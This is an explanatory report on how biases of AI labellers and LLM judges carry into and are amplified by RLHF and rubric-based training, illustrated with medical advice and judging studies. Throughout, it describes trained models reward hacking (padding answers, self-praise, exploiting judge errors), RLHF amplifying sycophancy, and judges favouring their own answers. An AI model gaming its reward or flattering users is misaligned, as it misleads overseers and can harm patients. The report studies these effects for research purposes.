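$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\times\exp\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\beta}\right)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\times\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

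Now suppose that an urgent referral and a routine appointment are equally good advice for two groups of patients, and that the starting model recommends each half the time. The labeller favours urgent referral in 55% of comparisons for the first group and 45% for the second. For the first group the reward gap is $\ln(0.55/0.45)\approx0.20$. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of urgent referral by $e^{2.0}\approx7.4$, so the model recommends it for 88% of these patients. For the second group the gap is −0.20, and the model recommends urgent referral for 12%.

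| β | First group referred | Second group referred |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 47% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

A gap of 10 percentage points in the labels has become a gap of 76 points at β = 0.1. If the groups are equally large, the overall referral rate is still 50%, so a developer who checks only that rate will see no change. Smaller biases also grow. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, the rate shifts from 50% to 53%, and at the same β that 53% would become 77%. They stress that the size of the effect in real systems remains unmeasured.

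At β = 1 the trained model reproduces the labeller's preferences, but only because the starting model was equally likely to refer or not. If it had started by referring 10% of the first group, training would have raised the rate to 12% at β = 1 and 45% at β = 0.1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls a policy that reproduces the reward model's preferences "preference matching". With no penalty, the policy always gives the response with the highest reward, even if that response was preferred only 55% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says this "preference collapse" does the most harm to groups that are underrepresented in the preference data.

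The same exponent that makes bias worse under strong optimisation reduces the damage from purely random errors. In the dialect example, a starting model with no preference between the answers, trained at β = 1, would give the better answer 82% of the time to the first group and 66% to the second. With stronger optimisation, at β = 0.1, it would do so more than 99.8% of the time for both.

### What the calculation assumes

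The 88% figure is correct if the reward model fits the labeller's preferences exactly, training reaches the best possible policy, and nothing else in the reward separates the two responses. In practice, none of these conditions fully holds.

A reward model needs many relevant labels to fit a labeller's judgements exactly. With fewer than about 400 comparable labels for a group, a 5-point lean is hard to tell from chance. The model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it may blur the difference in how the labeller treated two groups, or extend that difference to a third group that the labeller treated fairly.

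Full optimisation is just as unrealistic, since developers stop training early and a real model can't represent every possible policy. So the change is usually smaller than the formula predicts, though it may be in the same direction.

Other signals in the reward can outweigh the bias. Suppose urgent referral is clearly the better advice, so an unbiased labeller would choose it 80% of the time. The reward gap is then 1.39, and a bias that adds or subtracts 0.20 makes little difference. At β = 0.1, the model would refer more than 99.9% of both groups. A slight bias therefore matters most in close decisions, such as choosing between two reasonable treatments or two similar job applicants.

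The value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. The table uses the Bradley-Terry scale, while rubric scores often run from 0 to 1. Many rubric experiments also use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt and usually rescales their rewards. A small gap in reward can then strongly influence training if the answers differ in little else.

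Real training runs do use weak penalties. *BiasScope* (2026) reports a β of 0.01 for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model but aims at the same optimum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used no KL penalty by default in its medical training. The formula shows that the penalty may offer little protection in such runs, but not how far the policy actually moves from its starting point.

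### Which features grow

The referral example has only two responses. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general result for any measurable feature of a response. Their β is the inverse of the one used here. In the present convention, with $g(x,y)$ as the amount of the feature in response $y$, the theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

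The feature becomes more common exactly when, among the starting model's own responses, it goes together with a high value of $e^{r/\beta}$. For a feature that is either present or absent, the right-hand side becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

where $p$ is the share of starting responses with the feature, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ with and without it. The referral example, with $p=0.5$ and $m_1$ 7.4 times as large as $m_0$, gives a rise of 38 points, from 50% to 88%.

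Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, training has little effect on a feature that the starting model almost never shows. The size of β can also change the direction of the effect. Weak optimisation favours the kind of response with the higher average reward, but strong optimisation can favour a kind with a lower average if a few of its responses score very highly.

Shapira and colleagues prove this with a constructed case. As an illustration, suppose every response that agrees with a user's mistake scores 1. Responses that correct the mistake score 0, except for one in a hundred, which scores 2. At β = 1, training makes agreement more common. At β = 0.1, where optimisation is stronger, training favours the rare corrections that score 2, and agreement almost disappears. Average reward alone is therefore not enough to predict what strong optimisation will do.

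They mainly study sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. They tested three public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer. In one example, the user asked whether muscle can turn into fat and guessed that it can. In another, the user questioned a correct answer about US defamation law. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to agree and 64 when told to be accurate. The agreeing responses had a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

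The team then drew several responses per prompt from a different model and kept the one with the highest reward, a method known as best-of-N. Drawing more responses made the chosen answer more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement earned a higher reward, and more accurate on the others. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting model.

The same optimisation pushed behaviour in opposite directions on the two sets of prompts, as the theorem predicts, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The 30 to 40% figure is less certain, because the instructions to agree may also have produced a warmer or more confident style, and the reward models may have rewarded that style rather than the agreement.

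These reward models learned from human labels. Using AI feedback instead might avoid inheriting human annotators' bias, as Shapira and colleagues suggest, but it would not necessarily remove the problem. The theorem holds whoever supplies the labels, and flattery and agreement also biased the AI judges in JudgeBiasBench.

### A bias that the labelled text does not show

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a labeller's bias could pass to another model through unrelated text. If it could, a developer might not catch the bias by reading the responses the labeller prefers. They used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, one as the judge and one as the student in training. They told the judge that it loved cats, lions or pandas. The student, which had no such instruction, wrote five continuations of each list of numbers.

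The team inferred the main judge's preferences from the probabilities it assigned to number sequences, not from a verdict in words. For each sequence, they calculated how much more probable it was when the judge had the animal instruction than when it had a neutral one. They labelled the sequence with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected. They then used DPO to train one student on these labels and another on the reversed labels, and asked both to choose a favourite animal from a list of five.

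If the labels carried the bias, the first student should give the target animal a higher probability than the second on most questions. The table shows how often it did. The last column comes from a more ordinary judge, which chose between two sequences.

| Target animal | Judge's probabilities used as scores | Judge picks one of two |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 82% | 0% |
| Lion | 96% | 12% |
| Panda | 52% | 34% |

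For cats and lions, labels on meaningless numbers changed the student's stated preference, but for pandas the effect was close to chance. With the ordinary judge, every result was below 50%, meaning the preference moved in the wrong direction. A judge that had been trained to love the animal and also had the instruction did better for lions (84%) and pandas (62%) but reached only 2% for cats.

A second round of training didn't consistently strengthen the effect either. The effect grew for all three animals when the team trained students to imitate the preferred sequences, but shrank for all three under DPO.

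The experiment shows that reading the labelled text is not always enough to find a labeller's bias, but it doesn't show that ordinary AI feedback regularly carries hidden preferences. Magistrali and colleagues gave the judge and student the same architecture because earlier work had found stronger transfer between matching models. The clearest results also required access to the judge's internal probabilities over whole sequences, whereas an ordinary AI labeller compares two responses.

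### Known biases in a rubric judge

Rubric-based training provides more direct evidence, because an LLM judge scores the model's responses throughout training. In most such experiments, nobody knows the judge's biases in advance. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adding a known bias to the scoring. One judge scored each response against its rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the response contained a particular irrelevant feature. The features tested were particular words, a blessing, praise of the response itself, and a fixed format.

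The team trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on general instructions and on HealthBench's health conversations, with one bias at a time. In six of the eight combinations of dataset and bias, the model learned to exploit the bias. Its total reward kept rising while the judge's score without the bonus levelled off or fell.

| Training on HealthBench conversations | HealthBench score |
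|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.8 |
| No added bias | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for blessings | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

Training with an unaltered judge improved the health answers. A bonus for particular words or for blessings removed most of that gain, and a bonus for self-praise left the model worse than before training.

The timing fits Shapira and colleagues' theorem. The policy began exploiting some biases after fewer than 70 training steps and others after more than 450. It tended to start sooner when the feature had appeared mostly in already good responses, because training on quality then made the feature more common too. It never exploited two of the biases, blessings in general instructions and the fixed format in health answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare for the policy to discover, which matches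 the factor $p(1-p)$.

This is the clearest demonstration that an AI judge's bias can pass to the policy and become stronger. But a bonus of 0.5 is large, and none of the four biases was about a group of people.

### When medical scores rise and answers get worse

A judge can mislead a policy even without an artificial bonus. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares two judges used to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical prompts. The weaker judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used as their training judge, and the stronger was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no part in the training, scored the same responses on the same rubrics.

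Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. Early in training, all three panel members rejected 39% of the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit. By the end, they rejected 65%. The policy increasingly gained credit where the judge was wrong, so the error rate measured before training understated the problem. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

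GPT-4o-mini made ordinary grading mistakes, giving credit when a response met only part of a requirement, implied something without stating it, or only touched on the right topic. The HealthBench score of the model trained on its grades peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. When GPT-OSS-120B did the grading, the panel rejected 15 to 21% of new credits, with no upward trend, and the trained model's HealthBench score kept improving.

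*MetaRubric* tests for this kind of false credit by taking 1,000 responses that had received credit and removing the information or action that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of the cases it had originally credited, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. In one example, the criterion required the model to ask where a heart patient lived. The response only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gave credit. When the researchers trained a model on HealthBench with either judge, the training reward rose while the score from a panel of three stronger models fell.

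A better judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric is incomplete. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the panel also compared the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 86% of medical prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain, and 9% to checks on correctness or on things to avoid.

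*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* finds a similar reversal and traces much of it to the way rubrics add up points. The team trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the detailed criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. It fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the team had kept out of training. This second set covers whether the response makes the right decision for the patient, for example whether it states clearly that the patient needs emergency care.

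The trained model answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in long text. In another emergency, it wrote more than 2,000 characters before advising the user to call 911.

The team could see the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the training reward changed. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. Because the rubric adds its criteria together, a policy can make up for a missing decision with easy additions.

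Halving the maximum answer length did not fix the problem and left the score on the physicians' criteria at 27.1. A KL penalty with a β of 0.04 restored the score, but only because the model then learned very little. Changing how the criteria were combined recovered about a third of the loss. Scores on the held-out criteria fell less in science and dialogue than in medicine, and they rose in writing.

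In all these medical experiments, language models did the final grading. Physicians wrote some of the criteria, and the panel in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* agreed with human graders about as well as human graders usually agree with each other. But no clinicians compared answers from the trained and untrained models. The experiments show that a training judge's score can diverge from independent scores, and they make it likely, though not certain, that doctors would see the same decline.

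### Bias against groups of people

None of these experiments measured an AI labeller's bias against a demographic group and then measured it again in the policy trained on its labels. A direct test would record how often a labeller favours a response such as urgent referral for each group, train policies on its labels at several values of β, and compare the policies' referral rates with the rates in the labels. Until then, the 88% and 12% in the worked example remain predictions under stated assumptions.

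*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) proves that fairness transfers from a reward model to a policy trained with a KL penalty. It also describes how demographic skews in human preference data pass through reward models into trained models. Because the work starts from human data, it supports the mechanism but doesn't measure how much an AI labeller's bias would grow.

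Even a fair labeller does not fully protect against bias. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that optimisation can amplify a trait the labeller does not favour, including sexist content, if the trait tends to accompany better answers.

The closest evidence on demographic bias comes from *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026). A reward model scored the same response to two versions of a prompt that differed only in the race or gender mentioned. The scores were systematically higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person.

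Training does not amplify a constant bonus for one group's prompts, because the bonus raises the scores of all responses to a prompt equally. It therefore cancels out, both under GRPO and in the formula for the optimal policy.

The reward model also gave higher scores to content tailored to the group named in the prompt. This tendency does not cancel, so GRPO would push the policy to answer the two groups differently. Some tailoring is medically appropriate, for instance when a disease is more common in one sex. But if the tailoring rests on a stereotype, training would reward the policy for acting on that stereotype.

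## What has been found when AI models judge medical answers?

LLM judges agree closely with clinicians on some medical tasks and poorly on others. They do best when checking a narrow question against supplied evidence, and worse when rating broad qualities. In Rwanda, LLM judges found almost no demographic bias in about 3,000 answers, although local clinicians found problems with some of them.

Medical researchers already use AI models widely as judges. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, found 134 studies from January 2023 to February 2026 that used them, most often OpenAI's models. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) offers a framework for such judges. The judging studies described below tested the judges as evaluators and did not train models on their verdicts, but a developer could use the same judges to label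 training data.

### Five judges and six clinicians in Rwanda

In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) sampled 524 questions that Rwandan community health workers had written to simulate requests for clinical advice. Of these, 416 were in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. Language models and local clinicians had answered the questions.

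Six general practitioners with three to five years' experience, working in two groups of three, evaluated the answers. In each group, two doctors independently scored every answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including accuracy, omissions, likelihood of harm and understanding of the local context. If their scores differed by more than a point, they discussed the answer with the third doctor, who acted as supervisor. Five LLM judges then scored the answers on the same criteria. Their prompt included four examples of human scores and an instruction to ignore length.

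An AI judge counted as matching the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. The best judge, Claude 4.1 Opus, matched them on four of the 11 criteria.

| Judge | Criteria matched | Tendency | Effect of length | Change in Kinyarwanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4 | Mixed | 2.57 | +0.05 |
| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed | 1.11 | +0.24 |
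| GPT-5 | 2 | Too harsh on 8 | 1.20 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Too lenient on 8 | 3.38 | +0.10 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed | 1.98 | −0.13 |

The paper's discussion credits GPT-5 with only one match. The length column shows how much the odds of a higher score rise when an answer is one standard deviation longer. The clinicians' figure was 1.20. Claude was the judge closest to them overall, but length affected its scores far more than theirs. The last column shows how many more points a judge's scores differed from the clinicians' in Kinyarwanda than in English.

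Every AI judge failed at rating "potential for demographic bias". Nearly all of them gave every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians did not. The judges didn't fail in the same way when rating understanding of the local context, so unfamiliarity with Rwanda is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The study had no independent measure of bias, so it can't show that the clinicians were right about each answer. Bias is also hard to detect when answers are rated one at a time, because unequal treatment may be visible only when the advice to two patients is compared. Even so, a criterion on which every answer gets full marks has no effect on training, so a developer could put fairness in the rubric without making the policy any fairer.

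Combining the judges into "juries" helped little. A simple average of all five judges matched the clinicians on only one criterion. Williams and colleagues also weighted the judges to bring the average as close as possible to the clinicians' scores, and the best of these juries matched on five criteria. That figure may be optimistic, because they tested the jury on the same scores they had used to choose the weights. No weighting could have fixed the result on demographic bias, because the judges had all given perfect scores.

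The judges did agree with one another. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two raters actually agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree if each gave verdicts at random in their usual proportions. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Using a version that penalises large disagreements more heavily, the team found an average of 0.53 between pairs of judges, 0.32 between pairs of clinicians and 0.22 between a judge and a clinician. A developer therefore can't assume that doctors would agree with several judges just because those judges agree with each other.

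The clinicians were also biased, toward answers written by people. Their odds of giving a higher score were 2.65 times as great for those answers, while Gemini's were 1.66 times as great for answers from its own model family. Some of the clinicians' preference may be deserved, if local colleagues gave advice better suited to Rwanda.

Four of the five judges' ratings were further from the clinicians' in Kinyarwanda, although the change for Gemini was uncertain. MedGemma, Google's medical model, became much more lenient. The juries' ratings changed very little. The individual judges' shift resembles the loss of accuracy that Mire and colleagues found for African American Language (AAL), where a labeller that is acceptable for one group of speakers can be worse for another.

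Each human evaluation cost $9.17, while Claude, the most expensive AI judge, cost about 12 cents per answer, roughly 75 times less. Williams and colleagues conclude that juries might be good enough to screen out grossly unsuitable models, but that it would be premature to do without human experts. They used one simple prompt and expect adding Rwandan guidelines or better examples might narrow the gap.

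### Studies in which judges came close to physicians

OpenAI got a very different result when it checked its own grader for HealthBench. According to Williams and colleagues, GPT-4.1 judged whether answers met criteria written by clinicians, and the HealthBench team reported that the model was equivalent to human experts on all 34 criteria evaluated.

An AI judge also did well on real patients' questions at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, studied an assistant that answers questions before and after surgery, for example about fasting, medication or wound care. They collected 1,285 exchanges with 112 patients. For each exchange, two physicians independently decided whether the question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant had handled it properly. They settled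 disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary.

The judge followed the same steps and had access to the clinic's approved guidance. The team had refined the judge's prompt on 132 simulated questions and then left it unchanged. The judge gave the same classification as the physicians in 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.85. On the simpler question of whether the assistant's response was correct, it agreed with them 93.4% of the time, while a judge that approved every response would have agreed 72% of the time.

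The judge flagged 322 of the 357 responses that the physicians considered wrong. It also rejected 50 of the 928 they considered good, often because it required a more specific answer than they did. Both the judge and the assistant ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the result may not hold for answers from another model. Collaco and colleagues leave differences between patients to future work, so the 93% overall agreement could hide lower agreement for some groups of patients.

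A study of German exam-style questions also had a favourable result. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) took 3,800 questions from flashcards that medical students use to prepare for their state examination. Five language models answered them. Ten physicians, who could see the flashcard's own answer, marked the responses as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. All ten rated the answers to 200 of the questions, and at least two rated the answers to each of the others. Nine LLM judges did the same task.

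On the shared set, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority verdict 87.8% of the time (kappa 0.69), about as often as an individual physician agreed with the majority of the other nine (88.3%, kappa 0.71). The weakest judge, the small Gemma 3 4B, agreed with the physicians' majority 69.2% of the time (kappa 0.33). The questions tested medical knowledge and had short answers, which are much simpler to judge than advice to a patient.

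The physicians abstained more often than most of the AI judges. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash never abstained, and seven of the nine judges did so in at most about half a percent of cases. If a developer used such a judge to label answers, it would label every hard case, and the developer couldn't tell from the labels where a doctor would have abstained.

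### Replacing the experts at a German hospital

In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested three formats of judgement at University Hospital Essen. They used six open-weight models because a hospital can run these on its own computers, and European data protection law restricts sending patient data to outside companies. The models judged German documents, all of which clinicians had already evaluated.

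The judges scored summaries of medical reports and nursing notes from 1 to 5, chose the better of two discharge summaries, and looked for errors in letters that explained cancer findings to patients. The team then picked a judge that had done well in each format and calculated what would have changed if it had replaced the experts.

| Task | Judge | Effect of replacing the experts | 95% interval |
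|---|---|---|---|
| Score a summary from 1 to 5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Different score in 57.2% of decisions | 48.5–64.8% |
| Choose the better discharge summary | GPT-OSS-120B | Different verdict in 41.7% of comparisons | 26.9–58.4% |
| Find serious errors in patient letters | Qwen3-235B | Missed 10.2% of sections with errors | 5–18% |

The 57% overstates the problem because it includes differences of a single point, and the human benchmark for report summaries was itself an average error of about half a point. The direction of the differences is more worrying. On report summaries, the judge overrated accuracy by 0.66 points and succinctness by 1.31, and underrated thoroughness by 0.48. Random error would have gone both ways on each measure, so this is bias. If a judge gives nearly every summary high marks for accuracy, training a model on its scores can do little to make the model more accurate.

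The comparison of discharge summaries most resembles the preference labelling used in training. Each of the 35 pairs contained one summary by a clinician and one by Qwen3-235B. Across five criteria, experts preferred the human version 84.6% of the time and the AI version 7.4%, with the rest tied. The AI judge GPT-OSS-120B preferred the AI version 33.7% of the time. Reversing the order of the summaries changed 17% to 34% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and all six judges switched to the AI version more often than to the human one. Other judges favoured the AI summaries even more than Qwen3-235B, which had written them, so Pakull and colleagues suspect a general bias towards the style of AI text. A model trained on the judges' verdicts would learn that style whether or not clinicians wanted it.

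The judges' performance varied most at finding errors. The best judge caught 90% of the sections with serious errors but also raised many false alarms. MedGemma, with the same kind of prompt, caught 13%.

More detailed instructions did not reliably help. When the judges received the rulebook used to train the human raters, every model's 1-to-5 scores became less accurate. Worked examples improved some models' scores, but no type of prompt helped in all three formats. This makes it less certain that a better prompt would have helped the judges in Rwanda.

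One result from Essen seems to be weak evidence against the finding on demographic bias. Most judges were more than 92% accurate at deciding whether nursing documents contained stigmatising language, but the clinicians had found very little of it, so a judge that almost always answered "no" would also have been highly accurate.

### Why the results differ

Physicians write each HealthBench criterion for a particular case, and a judge marks it as met or not met. A criterion might require an answer to name certain drugs and doses. The physician has already decided what matters, and the judge only has to look for it. In the Rwanda study, the same requirement would fall under "alignment with medical consensus", scored from 1 to 5. The judge had to work out what the consensus required, notice what was missing and decide how many points it was worth. Two judges could notice the same faults and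 still consistently differ by a point because one was stricter.

The five-point scale can't be the whole explanation. Pakull and colleagues cite MedHELM, a medical benchmark that also used such a scale but reported higher agreement between its jury and clinicians than among the clinicians themselves. Yes-or-no questions can also be hard. The judges in Essen ranged from very good to nearly useless at answering "Does this section contain an error?", which doesn't specify where to look. The specificity of the question probably matters more than the number of possible scores.

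The choice of reference raters also matters, because an AI judge can more easily reproduce a standard that somebody has written down. The Mayo physicians assessed answers against approved guidance, which the judge also had, and the German physicians had a reference answer. In Rwanda, hospital and health officials chose doctors whose judgement would represent frontline care, and much of what such doctors know about local clinics isn't written in a rubric. How reliable clinicians are as a standard is a separate question, and some of the Rwandan disagreements may have been the clinicians' mistakes.

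The studies also applied different standards. Williams and colleagues tested whether scores were practically equivalent on each criterion, while Collaco and colleagues reported overall agreement and explicitly did not claim equivalence. To determine how much each factor contributes, the same judges and clinicians would have to assess the same answers in both formats.

The drawback of specific criteria is that a judge checks only what their author thought of. Training against medical rubrics has produced models that score well while giving worse advice. A specific criterion for demographic bias is especially hard to write, because its author would have to foresee how bias might appear in the particular case.

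### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge's preference for its own answers is hard to measure, because they may really be better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, got round this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. They took 620 questions that US physicians had asked while treating patients. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who had written them. For each answer, the measure of self-preference is

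$$\text{self-preference}=\bar r_{\text{others}}-r_{\text{own}}$$

where $r_{\text{own}}$ is the rank that a judge gives its own answer, and $\bar r_{\text{others}}$ is the average rank that the other seven judges give the same answer. A value of 1 means that a judge placed its own answer one position higher than the other judges did on average.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The reported averages imply that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

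Counting wins would have been a misleading way to measure self-preference. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99% of the competition, but the other judges also ranked them highly, so it placed them only 0.97 positions higher than those judges did. Qwen3.5-122B won only 30% of its comparisons but still ranked its own answers 0.73 positions higher than the other judges did.

Removing the scoring criteria left the average effect almost unchanged, at 1.26 positions. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced it by only 0.09. The judges therefore seem to respond to something in the text, such as style or the kind of reasoning, so hiding the author's name does not prevent the effect. In 200 simulated consultations the effect was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions. Longer answers to the physicians' questions also ranked higher, and doubling the length was associated with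 a gain of 1.31 positions.

The physicians' review of these answers was still incomplete, so the study doesn't show whether a model's own ranking or the other judges' rankings came closer to clinical opinion. Philipp and colleagues found similar favouritism in their German benchmark. Four of five judges marked their own model's answers as correct more often than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, marked its own answers as correct 4 points less often than the other families' judges did. Judges also favoured related models in five of six comparisons.

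In training, this matters most when the labeller is related to the model being trained, as is often the case when a company uses its own large model to train a smaller one. The labeller could then give medical errors in a familiar style better labels than correct advice in an unfamiliar one.

### Advice that changes with the patient

The judging studies provide little evidence on how a patient's background affects a verdict. Much more research has examined how it affects models' advice. The largest experiment, by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the team gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each presented with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same clinical details. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations on how urgent the case was, which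 tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to assess their mental health.

The models sometimes changed their recommendations based on the patient's background. They more often recommended advanced tests such as CT or MRI scans for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients. Some models also recommended mental health evaluations because of who the patient was rather than medical need. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the comparisons included a physician baseline and a version of each case without any identifying background. A difference from that version is strong evidence that the description of the patient caused the change.

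The pattern also appears in Chinese models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three popular ones and found that their clinical output varied with sex, ethnicity, income and insurance. Qwen, for example, suggested that women needed less pain medication.

The *Nature Medicine* results cover models from 2025 or earlier, and Mount Sinai itself calls them a snapshot. Researchers have since applied the method to specific symptoms. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) varied patient descriptions in 100 synthetic cases. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) audited six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini.

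A weakness in much of this research, according to the pain audit, is that studies rarely report how many answers change when the question stays the same. One earlier audit found that adding a demographic detail changed 20.3% of answers to medical exam questions. If a model gave a different answer 15% of the time on an identical repeat, most of that 20.3% would be instability. But instability alone would not consistently result in more scans for richer patients, so the income finding is stronger evidence of bias than a count of changed answers.

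### From biased advice to biased labels

Models that give biased advice may also give biased labels, but this is an inference rather than a finding. The inference is reasonable because the same model, with the same learned associations, does both jobs. A model that recommends scans more often for wealthy patients may also rate an answer that recommends one more highly when the patient is wealthy. But judging differs from advising, because a judge sees an answer that somebody else has written and often has a rubric or reference answer that limits its discretion.

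The judging studies give fair support to a weaker claim, that AI judges overlook bias. Besides the Rwandan result, the evidence includes a small experiment in *The Biased Oracle* (2025). Members of the research team rated the empathy of medical explanations that GPT-4o had written for different patients, and their ratings differed between explanations for African and European women. The scores from GPT and Claude as judges did not differ significantly between the two groups. There were only 40 human ratings per group, and *The Biased Oracle* acknowledges that the raters may have been biased themselves. The Essen result on stigmatising language is weak evidence against the claim.

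There is little evidence for the stronger claim that AI judges prefer worse advice for some patients. None of the judging studies changed a patient's race or income and checked whether the preferred answer changed. The closest evidence comes from *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, where a reward model favoured content tailored to the group named in the prompt, but tailored content is not necessarily worse advice.

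The difference between the two claims matters for training because a labeller that misses bias leaves the policy's existing bias in place, while one that shares the bias can make it worse.

### How a patient could be harmed

None of these studies traced a label's effect through training to a patient's care, but together their findings suggest a plausible path. Suppose two women describe the same abdominal pain to a health assistant. One mentions that she is a lawyer, and the other that she cleans offices and is behind on her rent. A scan now and a few days of observation are both defensible. Before reinforcement learning, the model recommends a scan to 70% of patients like the lawyer and 55% of patients like the cleaner. These numbers are invented, but the gap is in the direction that Omar and colleagues found.

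An AI labeller then scores the model's answers one at a time. Observation is reasonable advice, so the labeller gives it full marks for avoiding bias, as the judges did in Rwanda, and rates the two recommendations equally. Equal rewards don't change the optimal policy's balance between them. The model may learn to write clearer answers, but it still recommends scans to 55% of the cleaners and 70% of the other group. If one patient in 50 has a condition that only an early scan would catch, then among 1,000 patients in each group, the cleaners get 150 fewer scans and three more of them are diagnosed late.

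Now suppose the labeller slightly shares the bias and prefers observation for the cleaner in 55% of comparisons. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy would recommend a scan to only 14% of patients like her. The cleaners would then have about 11 more late diagnoses than the lawyers.

The usual checks could miss both versions. If the developer evaluates the finished model with another LLM judge, that judge may also give it a perfect score for fairness. A doctor who reads only the cleaner's conversation will find the advice defensible, because the unfairness lies in how it differs from the advice the lawyer received.

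Bias can also do harm when the recommendation is the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that a model may add assumptions about a patient's lifestyle, pain or willingness to follow treatment, which can influence how a clinician interprets the case. If the assistant's summary describes the cleaner as unlikely to return for a follow-up, the next doctor may take her symptoms less seriously. A judge that checks only the recommended treatment would miss this.

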